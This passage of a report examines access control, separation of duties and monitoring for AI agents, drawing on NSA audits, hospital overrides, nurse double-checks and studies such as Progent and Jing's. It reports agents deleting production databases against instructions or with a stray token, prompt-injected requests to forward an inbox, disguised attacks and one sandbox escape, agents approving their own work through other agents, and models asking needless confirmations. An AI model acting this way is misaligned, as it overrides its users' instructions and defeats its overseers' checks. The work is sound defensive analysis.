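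The NSA had fully carried out two of the seven measures. It had designed a tiered administration system that bases each administrator's access on their assigned tasks, and it had identified its system administrators and removed privileged access from those who didn't need it. It had partly introduced stronger log-in checks and a rule requiring two people to be present in data centres. It had failed to monitor all privileged users with suitable technology, and to reduce the number of privileged users and the number of people authorised to move data on removable media.

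The NSA tried to reduce the number of people with privileged access, but before the leak it did not know how many there were, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General. Officials had used a spreadsheet, but they no longer had it when the auditors asked for it. The list of people authorised to use removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In the summer of 2013 the agency took privileged access away from a group of users and made them justify getting it back. This was a sensible way to find out who needed it, but the agency then reported the new count as a reduction without a reliable earlier figure to compare it with. The number of privileged users rose steadily afterwards, as did the number of people authorised to use removable media.

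This is good evidence that even an agency with expert staff, a large budget and a recent disaster can fail to find out who has access to what. It is much weaker evidence about whether the reforms made theft harder, because the auditors checked whether the NSA had carried them out, not their effect. The auditors also chose the four sites they visited without statistical sampling, so the unlocked server racks they found at three of them can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole agency. The growing number of privileged users doesn't prove that there were too many. The NSA replied that its mission requirements shift daily, and some of the new privileged users may well have needed the access. Checking this would have required comparing their permissions with their activity, but the technology for monitoring that activity was one of the reforms the NSA had not finished.

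### Breaking the glass in hospitals

Too little access can also do harm, most obviously in a hospital. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, argues that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, so clinicians need a way around them in an emergency. Many record systems provide an override, known as breaking the glass. At Texas Children's, a hospital system in Houston, anyone who opens a record with this protection must document a reason before the system grants access.

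Overrides work as a safeguard only if they are rare enough for someone to check. Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on overrides in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, and found their use too frequent and widespread to count as exceptional. Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was huge and staff often gave stock or uninformative reasons. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study with similar results, in which about 12,300 staff, or 45% of users, had authorised themselves to open roughly half of 100,000 patient records.

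These figures don't quite measure the share of legitimate needs that the rules failed to foresee. A nurse who is curious about a neighbour can pick "emergency" from a menu just as a doctor with a dying patient can, and the log entries will look the same. The logs also leave out staff who needed a record and gave up, or who borrowed a colleague's login. The figures do show that the rules fitted the work badly. Adding more barriers may not help, since the American Medical Association warns that requiring an override for every employee's own health record takes clinicians' time away from patients.

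Rostad and Edsberg found that the logs were better used to identify regular needs that the hospital could meet with ordinary permissions. Staff had revealed these needs when they gave informative reasons. The thesis concludes more broadly that access should follow the process of care, so that what a clinician can open depends on what is happening to the patient. Researchers now propose something similar for agents, whose permissions would depend on the task.

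### Why agents are harder to restrict

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with phone apps. An app usually has one purpose. Its developer lists the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can read the code to check whether it needs them. An agent is given only a request in ordinary language and in effect writes a new program for each one, so there is no fixed code to review in advance.

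In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and comment on it, but do nothing else in GitLab. The user then asks for a summary of the issue. The agent no longer needs to write anything, but it may need to read another issue that 745 depends on, and it can't know that until it opens 745. No administrator could have set those permissions before the user made the requests.

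Companies mostly deal with this difficulty by granting broad access. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan writes that agents typically receive a fixed set of credentials covering every task their role might involve. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), most also receive a tool's full set of permissions, such as access to an entire file system when they need only one project's files. Permission to run commands is especially broad when an agent works under a developer's account, because a single command can read, delete or send anything the developer can access.

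Giving an agent fewer tools helps only a little. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks for building agents and found that they controlled which tools an agent had but did not, by default, check whether each call was authorised. An agent allowed to send email could therefore send anything to anyone.

Many products instead ask the user to approve risky steps. Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. This rate doesn't show whether users were careless, because it doesn't show how many of the harmful requests they approved. If at least 93% of the requests were harmless, approving 93% of them could be reasonable.

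### Why agents are also easier to restrict

Taking access away from employees can suggest distrust, and people who lose a permission they need must stop work and ask for it back. A company can start an agent on every task with no permissions, add what the task requires and withdraw it seconds after the last tool call, without causing offense. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation, so that the agent never holds a lasting secret that could leak through a log. In support of this kind of prevention, Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however sophisticated its reasoning.

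A company can also find out what access an agent needs by experiment. It can have the agent redo last month's tickets on a copy of the company's systems, removing one permission at a time to see which tickets the agent can no longer close. An employer can't have a human employee redo a past month's work with less access.

Wrongly refusing access also generally does less harm when the user is an agent rather than a doctor. A doctor who can't open a record may have only minutes to treat a patient, whereas a coding agent that can't open a table returns an error, and the ticket waits for a developer. Agents on urgent work, such as restoring a failed service, are an exception and may need something like the hospital override. The company could at least require an informative reason for each override, since repeated typing doesn't tire an agent.

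### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it, although he had told it to change nothing during a code freeze. The database contained records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin later restored the data, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

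The agent's credentials were valid, and it needed a database to build the application, but it didn't need permission to change or delete anything in the live one. With write access only to a development copy, it could have made the same mistake and destroyed nothing of value. Withholding permission to delete live data would have prevented the deletion even if the agent failed to follow Lemkin's code freeze, which was only an instruction.

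A case from April 2026 shows how a company can grant a dangerous permission without realising it. An agent running in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working on a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The volume also contained backups. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete storage.

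Limiting the token to managing domains would have prevented the deletion, as would storing it where the agent could not read it. Keeping backups under a separate permission would have made the deletion much less serious. These precautions have long been used with human administrators. But a human administrator who found a stray token would probably have hesitated before using it to delete a volume, and companies have long relied on that hesitation without writing it into any permission. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, therefore advises against letting an agent judge whether a tool call is appropriate without an independent check, and recommends human review before high-risk changes.

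### Checking every tool call

A company can put a separate program between an agent and its tools to check each call against a set of rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows.

In the Progent paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so a language model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the language model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox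 to a stranger. Progent blocks the agent's attempt to do so because no rule allows it to send email, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

The language model that writes the rules is the weak point, since planted text might mislead it just as it misleads the agent. Progent therefore passes every proposed change to a solver, a program that uses logic to determine whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. Changes that allow no new calls take effect automatically, and the rest need approval. This guarantees that Pᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Pᵢ unless someone has approved the expansion, where Pᵢ is the set of calls allowed at step i. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious text in a tool's output could lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver check prevents this only if whoever approves expansions refuses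 the bad ones.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks of agents facing planted instructions. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel booking and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, which has ten other scenarios. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, and when the researchers tried other models on AgentDojo, usefulness fell only marginally at most. Attacks designed with Progent in mind succeeded only slightly more often.

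These results are impressive, but the solver's guarantee doesn't explain them. To simulate a careless user, the researchers approved every expansion automatically, so the check on expansions blocked nothing. The fall from 39.9% to 1.0% therefore measures how well a language model wrote the rules for these tasks. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer's workload need not be heavy.

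The main tests also used GPT-4o, an old model that is easy to mislead. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it, which is a similar proportional improvement but a much smaller absolute one. The benchmarks mostly cover office tasks. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that nobody has tested runtime checks like these in software repositories, where planted commands would be harder to spot because documentation often contains real ones. Progent's simplest installation, which works without altering the agent, can't check the agent's built-in tools. For a coding agent, those might include the tool that runs commands.

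MiniScope, the system Zhu and colleagues used to examine the connectors, takes its permissions from the services instead of having a language model write them. Services such as Gmail already group their operations into scopes, the permissions a user sees when connecting an app. The agent submits a plan listing its calls. MiniScope treats a scope that covers more operations as more sensitive, and calculates the least sensitive set of scopes that covers the plan. It then asks the user to allow any scope not yet granted, either once or always. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and rejects calls outside the granted scopes.

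The calculation does better than asking a language model to choose. Commercial models found the smallest set of scopes 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. MiniScope added only 1–6% to the time a task took. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it interrupted the user for 18–60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks it stops, so its security depends on the guarantee that no call exceeds the granted scopes. Those scopes can still allow harmful calls. Permission to send Slack messages typically covers everyone in the workspace, so MiniScope would not stop the agent from sending a message to the wrong person.

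A task also may not have a single smallest set of permissions. Suppose an agent can correct an invoice either by reading the entire invoice table or by reading and changing one row. Neither permission includes the other, so someone has to decide which counts as less privilege. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope settles such cases with a cost formula and does not discuss whether its answer is the only minimum.

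MiniScope's simulation also shows how standing access can return. A user who always chose "always allow" had to confirm only the first few requests. After that, the agent held every permission it would need and MiniScope stopped prompting. Each call was authorised, but the permissions outlasted the tasks. *CreepScope* (2026) treats authorising calls and removing leftover access as separate properties, since a system can check every call correctly and still leave an agent with access it has finished using. Agents therefore still need permission reviews. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) proposes that security teams record the gap between a coding agent's task and its authority as they would record a software flaw. The record would stay open until someone narrows the access, adds a missing control or formally accepts the risk.

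No agreed standard exists for comparing these systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should report wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as the share of attacks prevented. If they reported only the share of attacks prevented, a system that refused every call would get a perfect score.

### When every step is permitted

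Suppose the company has limited the coding agent on the invoice ticket to reading three tables and changing one repository, and both permissions expire tonight. To reproduce the fault, the agent copies a few hundred real invoices into a test file and submits the file with its fix. Every contractor with access to the repository can now read those customers' records. The agent needed both permissions for the task, so checking each call separately would give no reason to block either step.

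The problem gets worse with several agents. The coding agent might write its findings in the ticket, and a customer-support agent might read tickets and email customers. Neither agent can both read the database and write to outsiders, but together they can. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewing permissions one at a time misses both such combinations and agents that can't open sensitive data themselves but can approve access for others.

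Parisel's remedy is to map which agents can influence which others. An arrow runs from agent A to agent B if A can write somewhere that B reads, or if the two can exchange messages, but only if their combined permissions span more of the organisation than a threshold the company sets. A reviewer then assesses each agent as though it also held the permissions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. This deliberately overstates the danger, because an agent that can influence another doesn't necessarily control it. Parisel offers a worked example but no measurements from a real company, so it's unclear how many false alarms the method would raise.

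Noyan suggests banning dangerous combinations of permissions, for instance by denying an agent write access to a shared repository while it can read customer records. Removing excess permissions makes this more practical because it leaves fewer pairs to review. The coding agent's original 230 permissions form 230 × 229 / 2 = 26,335 possible pairs, while the 13 it used form 78.

Harm can also come from using a single permission too often. An agent allowed to delete outdated records one at a time can delete ten thousand of them, and a rule that checks each call in isolation will allow every deletion. A cap of twenty deletions per ticket would block the twenty-first, but fifty copies of the agent, each working on its own ticket, could still delete a thousand records without any copy exceeding the cap.

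## Separation of duties: requiring a second party

Some permissions are dangerous however narrowly an organisation grants them. Someone has to pay suppliers, for example, and a person who can do that alone can also send money to a friend. Separation of duties divides the steps of such an operation between different parties, so that a dishonest insider needs an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. The other party may also catch honest mistakes.

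### Static and dynamic separation

Suppose a company pays its suppliers in two steps. A clerk creates a payment by entering the supplier, the amount and a bank account, and then somebody approves it. Under static separation, no employee may be able to do both. An administrator can check this by comparing the list of employees who can create payments with the list of those who can approve them.

Under dynamic separation, an employee may hold both roles but may not perform both steps of one operation. Anna can create payment 1147 and approve payment 1148, which Ben created, but she can't approve 1147. This is practical in an office too small for two separate groups, although the payment system has to record who created each payment. It also makes collusion easier, since Anna and Ben can each create false invoices and approve the other's.

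If one employee in 1,000 would commit fraud, two picked at random would both be willing about one time in a million. But if a dishonest clerk can choose among 20 approvers, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of them is also dishonest, so the payment system should pick the approver.

David Clark and David Wilson included separation of duties in a formal model of computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military systems of the time mainly controlled who could read secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses cared more about preventing improper changes to their records, including changes by authorized users. In their model, users can change protected data only by running certified programs, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. The system stores a list of which user may run which program on which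 data. For example, a program that issues payments might run only with a matching order and delivery record.

The model separates duties with two rules. The list must divide the steps of a sensitive operation among different users, and whoever certifies a program may not run it. A company could easily break the second rule by letting a coding agent edit the tests that decide whether its code is acceptable.

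The strictest version is two-person control, in which nobody may be alone with the thing being protected. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that people who handle nuclear weapons routinely work this way, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. Under the US military's definition, both people must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure, so a companion who doesn't understand the work doesn't count. (The rule for data centres that the NSA had only partly introduced by the time of the 2016 audit was of this kind.)

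### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals offer some of the best evidence on whether a second person helps, because many require two nurses to check certain drugs and observers can count the errors. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as saying that a syringe contains five millilitres.

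*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses carried one out for 93.5% of them. Only 36 of those checks, covering 1.0% of the doses that required one, were independent, and the rest were primed.

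The required checks had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. This is fair evidence that primed checks do little, but almost none about independent checks, because there were only 36 of them. Where policy left the choice to the nurses, they double-checked 26% of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. People may check better when they have a reason to, or the nurses who volunteered for extra checks may have been more careful anyway.

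Other studies are inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review of 13 studies, rated three as good. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only compliance. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) accepted that good studies are scarce but defended selective use of double checks in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. That position is reasonable, since a lack of good studies isn't evidence that the checks fail. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses identified more errors than one in a simulated patient-care scenario.

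Second checks seem to lose their independence for ordinary reasons. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 publications and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the drug was low-risk all discouraged proper checks. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, describes the required second signature as "performative at best". One nurse there saw no point in rechecking a dose that hadn't changed for three shifts, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

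Nurses nevertheless think highly of double-checks. In *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals, and 86% believed such checks could catch one person's errors. Yet 45% said both checkers sometimes make the same mistake, 15% admitted to sometimes relying too much on the other person, and 30% said some of their colleagues did.

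### The cost of shared blind spots

When two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, the second adds less than it seems to. Suppose each of them misses a fraction m of harmful requests, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Score a reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score then has mean m and variance m(1 − m), so the covariance of the two scores is ρm(1 − m). The chance that both reviewers miss is the product of the means plus the covariance:

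P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Dividing by m and subtracting from 1 gives the share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches, which is (1 − m)(1 − ρ). The table shows both quantities for reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful requests.

| Correlation ρ | Harmful requests that both miss | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
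| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If two reviewers each miss 10% of cases and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, they will both miss 5.5% of cases. A company that assumes their misses are independent will expect only 1%, underestimating its failures by a factor of 5.5. Making reviewers more independent can also reduce joint misses more than improving their skill. In this example, training both reviewers until they each miss only 5% would cut joint misses to 2.6%, whereas removing the correlation without changing their skill would cut them to 1%.

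Schwappach and colleagues cite an older hospital comparison that gives a rough idea of ρ for nurses. Wards with double-checks had 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications, compared with 2.98 on wards with single checks. If the second check explains the whole difference, it caught 29% of the errors that a single check would have missed. For a nurse who would miss 10% of errors alone, that implies a correlation of about 0.68. The 10% is a guess, but even at 30% the correlation would be 0.59.

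Adding reviewers may not solve the problem of correlated errors. Suppose each reviewer misses a share m of harmful requests, and reviewers always judge alike in a share ρ of cases and independently in the rest. The share of harmful requests that all n reviewers miss is then ρm + (1 − ρ)mⁿ. With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, a third reviewer lowers joint misses only from 5.5% to 5.05%, and no number of reviewers can bring them below 5%.

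### Bribing two officials

Some laboratory experiments on the "four eyes" rule, which requires two people to agree to a decision, suggest that a second person can do harm. The calculation above leaves out this possibility because it assumes a second reviewer is useless at worst.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 people play a bribery game whose instructions never mentioned bribery. One player could send up to 12 units of money to an official, and the experimenter tripled the amount. An official who accepted could keep the money and do nothing, or return a favour that gave the briber 16 units but cost the official 4 and the public 24. The public's losses were taken from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same players met for ten rounds, so an official who returned favours might expect further bribes.

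With one official, corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time. Schikora then had two officials decide jointly. The honest choice prevailed if they couldn't agree, so either could veto the deal. If each had independently gone along with a quarter of deals, about 6% would have succeeded. Instead, 47% succeeded when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it.

Officials who disagreed could exchange messages for a minute. From these messages and the officials' later choices, Schikora concludes that arguments about profit crowded out arguments about the public, and that pairs were better than individuals at seeing that cooperating with the briber was profitable. Bribers also offered pairs somewhat larger bribes, which may explain part of the increase.

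Later experiments on the four-eyes principle had mixed results. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) found that groups were more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany, except among German women. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the principle to the people paying the bribes. It made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle* (Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues, 2024) let students and finance professionals take money from 16 other people. Participants took around two thirds of it, and pairs behaved much like individuals.

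In Schikora's game, both officials profited from the same bribe, and neither could report the other or lose a job. An accounts clerk who gains nothing from a false invoice is in a different position. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against choosing an approver who shares the requester's bonus than against having an approver at all.

### Whether more guards mean more security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, describes three ways this can happen. Every new guard might be an insider working for the attackers, who could betray and defeat the whole force (a common-mode error). Guards may also try less hard because they expect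 colleagues to step in (social shirking), and an organisation that feels well protected may take greater risks (overcompensation).

Bunn accepted that guards affect one another's performance but objected to the numbers. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn found it more plausible that each extra guard reduces everyone's current effectiveness by a proportion, such as 15%. If any one effective guard can stop an attack, n guards who are each effective with probability e succeed with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which gives these results:

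| Number of guards | Success if each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Success if each extra guard multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Separation of duties usually means going from one party to two, which improves security under both assumptions. The disagreement is about having more than two. Bunn also pointed out that nobody had public data on how strong these effects are at real sites, and that a very small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule.

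Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's argument and found support for two of its three mechanisms. Infiltration made the simulated system backfire, and shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself. But the simulation assumes that the capacity to supervise guards stays constant as their number grows, which makes problems almost certain. Ghaffarzadegan also summarises other replies, including those of Yellman, who thought Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls, and Carroll, who argued that redundancy mainly makes people feel safe.

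The danger of infiltration depends on what the added person can do alone. A new guard gets a weapon and learns the layout of the site, whereas a payment approver who can only approve or refuse payments gains much less power to do harm. A company that adds an AI reviewer should likewise let it read and refuse proposed changes, but not make its own.

### Four roles for one agent

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports the most detailed test of separated duties for an AI agent. Jing placed four roles between an agent and the operating system. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate, an ordinary program with a file of 17 rules, allows the action, refuses it or asks a person to decide. An executor runs only approved actions, and an auditor periodically reviews a ledger that records each decision and its result. The agent can't alter the gate, the rules or the ledger.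 Each approval works once, and only for the exact file that the gate inspected.

Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 harmless tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 faults such as a missing rule file. Five of the disguised actions could never have run, so Jing excluded them from the main measure of attack success. These are the results for four of the eight versions that Jing compared:

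| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | 0 of 54 |
| A simple rule-based gate | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 0 of 54 |
| All four roles | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

A sandbox is a part of the operating system that enforces limits on which files a program can change. Jing's sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past the four roles. Jing stresses that the separated roles don't account for this improvement, which is an application of least privilege. The number of stopped attacks credited to each layer depends on the order in which Jing added the layers, since a sandbox tried first might have stopped some of the attacks that the gate caught. When Jing removed the real sandbox in a separate test, 45 of 88 attacks went from refused to executed.

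Separating the roles helped most clearly against attempts to change a file after the gate had approved it. Having the executor inspect the file again, instead of relying on the gate's decision, raised the share of blocked approval attacks from 61.3% to 90.3%. It made no difference to the disguised attacks.

The 7.7% figure is less reliable than it looks because Jing calculated it using a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could be judged took effect, or 7.6%. The rates nearly match, but the model had predicted that five other attacks would succeed. Three of the five real successes deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, one was an artefact of the test, and one was a genuine escape.

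The headline figure also covers only disguised attacks. The same configuration had a "false allow" rate of 23.0%, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. Jing counted every request for human approval as granted, because an agent working alone might approve itself. An attentive human approver would presumably have refused some of these operations.

The gate refused none of the 54 harmless tasks, but six (11.1%) passed the gate and then failed because they needed folders that the sandbox did not allow. Jing originally counted 11 refusals (20.4%), but a review showed that the model of the sandbox had misclassified five read-only tasks as attempts to change files. A company could probably prevent many of the six remaining failures by giving the gate and the sandbox the same list of folders.

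### Telling the agent to ask first

A simpler arrangement would be to instruct the agent to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, and had each judge 150 of the cases five times. Together the models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised attacks.

These percentages overstate the failure because Jing counts a model that followed the instruction and asked for approval the same as one that went ahead. But the counting rule doesn't account for all of the failure. GPT-6 Astra chose to execute in 67.3% of all its answers and never refused. Even if it executed every harmless case, which made up a fifth of the total, it must also have chosen to execute in at least 59% of its answers on the other cases. Jing reports that the model treated a bare request to execute as sufficient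 authorisation.

The other two models sometimes made the opposite mistake and asked for confirmation on harmless tasks. Claude Opus 5 did so in 28.0% of its answers on these tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 62.7%. A person who had to answer all those requests would soon be tempted to stop reading them.

### Records that vanished from the ledger

An auditor can review only what the ledger contains. Jing's ledger was complete when actions arrived one at a time, but when several processes wrote to it at once, they overwrote one another's entries without warning. Two simultaneous writers lost 9.66% of records, four lost 21.93% and eight lost 31.32%. The program that read the ledger also silently skipped damaged lines.

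A lock that makes writers take turns eliminated the losses in tests with up to eight writers, though each entry then took about 4.5 times as long to write. The software company with fifty copies of its coding agent would need something similar, and should test it with fifty writers. The losses were one of four defects that Jing's tests exposed and the design review had missed. Another was a bug that made two kinds of request always fail, which looked like strictness in the overall results.

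### Using one model to check another

Jing's gate is a fixed program. Many companies would find it more natural to have a second AI agent review the first one's work, since an agent can judge whether a change makes sense as well as whether it breaks a rule. If both agents run on the same model, they are likely to miss many of the same problems.

Two copies of the same model may not make all the same mistakes. Jing found that a model's five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. A second copy would therefore catch some of what the first missed by chance, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. Variation also makes it easier for an agent to get a harmful request approved if it can resubmit the request after a rejection. If a reviewer has an independent 10% chance of missing a harmful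 request on each attempt, the request has a 65% chance of getting through within ten attempts.

Published measurements suggest that different models share mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This figure can't be used as ρ because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Kim and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. For two copies of a model that misses 10% of harmful requests, the second copy catches 45% of the first one's misses if ρ is 0.5, falling to none if ρ is 1.

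Using reviewers from different developers doesn't help much if every reviewer is poor. In Jing's test of instructions, going by each model's majority answer, Claude Opus 5 stopped six of 59 disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stopped three and GPT-6 Astra stopped none. A company that required approval from all three would have stopped nine at most, so at least 50 of the attacks (85%) would have passed.

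A reviewer that works differently from a model may add more than a second model would. Jing observes that fixed rules can miss a disguised action that a model would understand, while a model can be fooled by wording that sounds like authorisation but has no effect on fixed rules. A company can also give an AI reviewer the original ticket and the proposed change but withhold the coding agent's explanation of why the change is safe. This makes the check independent in a way that the nurses' checks seldom were, and software can enforce the condition every time, which a busy ward can't. The two agents might still share a blind spot, but the coding agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to accept its mistake.

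### When agents approve one another

To enforce a rule that the requester and the approver must differ, systems usually compare account names. This works reasonably well for employees, because two accounts normally mean two people. Jing quotes an August 2026 analysis in which Kovrr observes that a human cannot approve their own request, but "Agents can, by routing through each other."

Suppose the software company requires a review agent to approve every change the coding agent makes. If the coding agent can start new agents and give them instructions, it could start one to approve the change. The log would show two accounts and a valid approval, but one party would have controlled both steps. The same would be true if the coding agent could edit the review agent's instructions. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because an agent told to finish a ticket may treat a missing approval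 as another task to delegate.

Separation of duties between agents therefore requires that they have separate identities and that neither controls the other. The coding agent should not be able to change the reviewer's instructions, memory or permissions, and Parisel's map of which agents can influence which others could show whether it can. Two agents that approve each other's work also need attention, because each might come to depend on the other's cooperation, much as Anna and Ben do.

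Separation of duties can also fail when an agent holds an engineer's access token. If the agent submits a change under its own account and approves it with the engineer's token, the system records a human approval that no human gave. Such cases may not be rare, since just over half of engineers in the Palo Alto Networks findings logged agents' actions as their own.

Evidence on how often any of this happens is lacking. Jing's study excludes collusion between agents, so the fall from 98.3% to 7.7% applies to a single agent facing a gate it can't influence, and may not hold when the gate is itself an agent.

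### When people approve nearly everything

Having a person approve requests prevents agents from approving each other, provided the person reads the requests. After a long run of harmless requests, people tend to stop reading them carefully, which is called approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code approve its own actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

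An approval rate doesn't show how many harmful requests got through. To find out whether its approvers are paying attention, a company would have to plant some requests that deserve refusal and count how many the approvers grant. Nuclear sites test their guards similarly, with mock attackers, but Bunn notes that the guards know when a test is taking place, which makes the result less realistic. A company can avoid this problem by mixing the planted requests in with real ones.

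Careful checking also takes a lot of time. The double-checks on the children's wards took an average of 6.4 minutes each. If fifty copies of the coding agent each closed a hundred tickets a day and each ticket needed a check of that length, the company would need 67 people checking tickets for eight hours a day. It would more likely hire two, who would have about 12 seconds for each ticket.

A company can make careful review practical by requiring it for fewer actions. For example, automatic rules could handle routine edits to a test environment, while people approve only operations that are hard to reverse, such as deleting live data or changing who has access to it.

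## Behavioural baselines for staff: how they work and how often they are right

An insider can hold only the permissions the job requires, obtain every required approval, and still copy the customer list for a competitor. Access controls cannot distinguish that download from earlier legitimate ones. Monitoring software can compare it with a behavioural baseline, which describes what the person normally does, and alert an analyst when a day's activity looks different. The method assumes that harmful insiders behave unusually and that not too many harmless people do.

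### From a log entry to an alert

Suppose Elena works in accounts payable. Her computer and the company's servers record when she logs on, which files she opens, what she prints and whom she emails. The software first has to establish which records are hers, which can be hard. Maloof and Stephens (2007), in *elicit*, monitored a corporate network and found that 83% of captured events didn't initially identify a user. They assigned 65% of those events to somebody by looking at who had been active on the same machine shortly before and after. On a sample of 100, their assignments matched those of two network engineers 99 times.

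The software then turns Elena's records into daily features, such as the number of files she downloaded or pages she printed. Raw counts can mislead, because a single search command across a shared drive produces many file events. Maloof and Stephens therefore grouped events together when more than 20 occurred in rapid succession.

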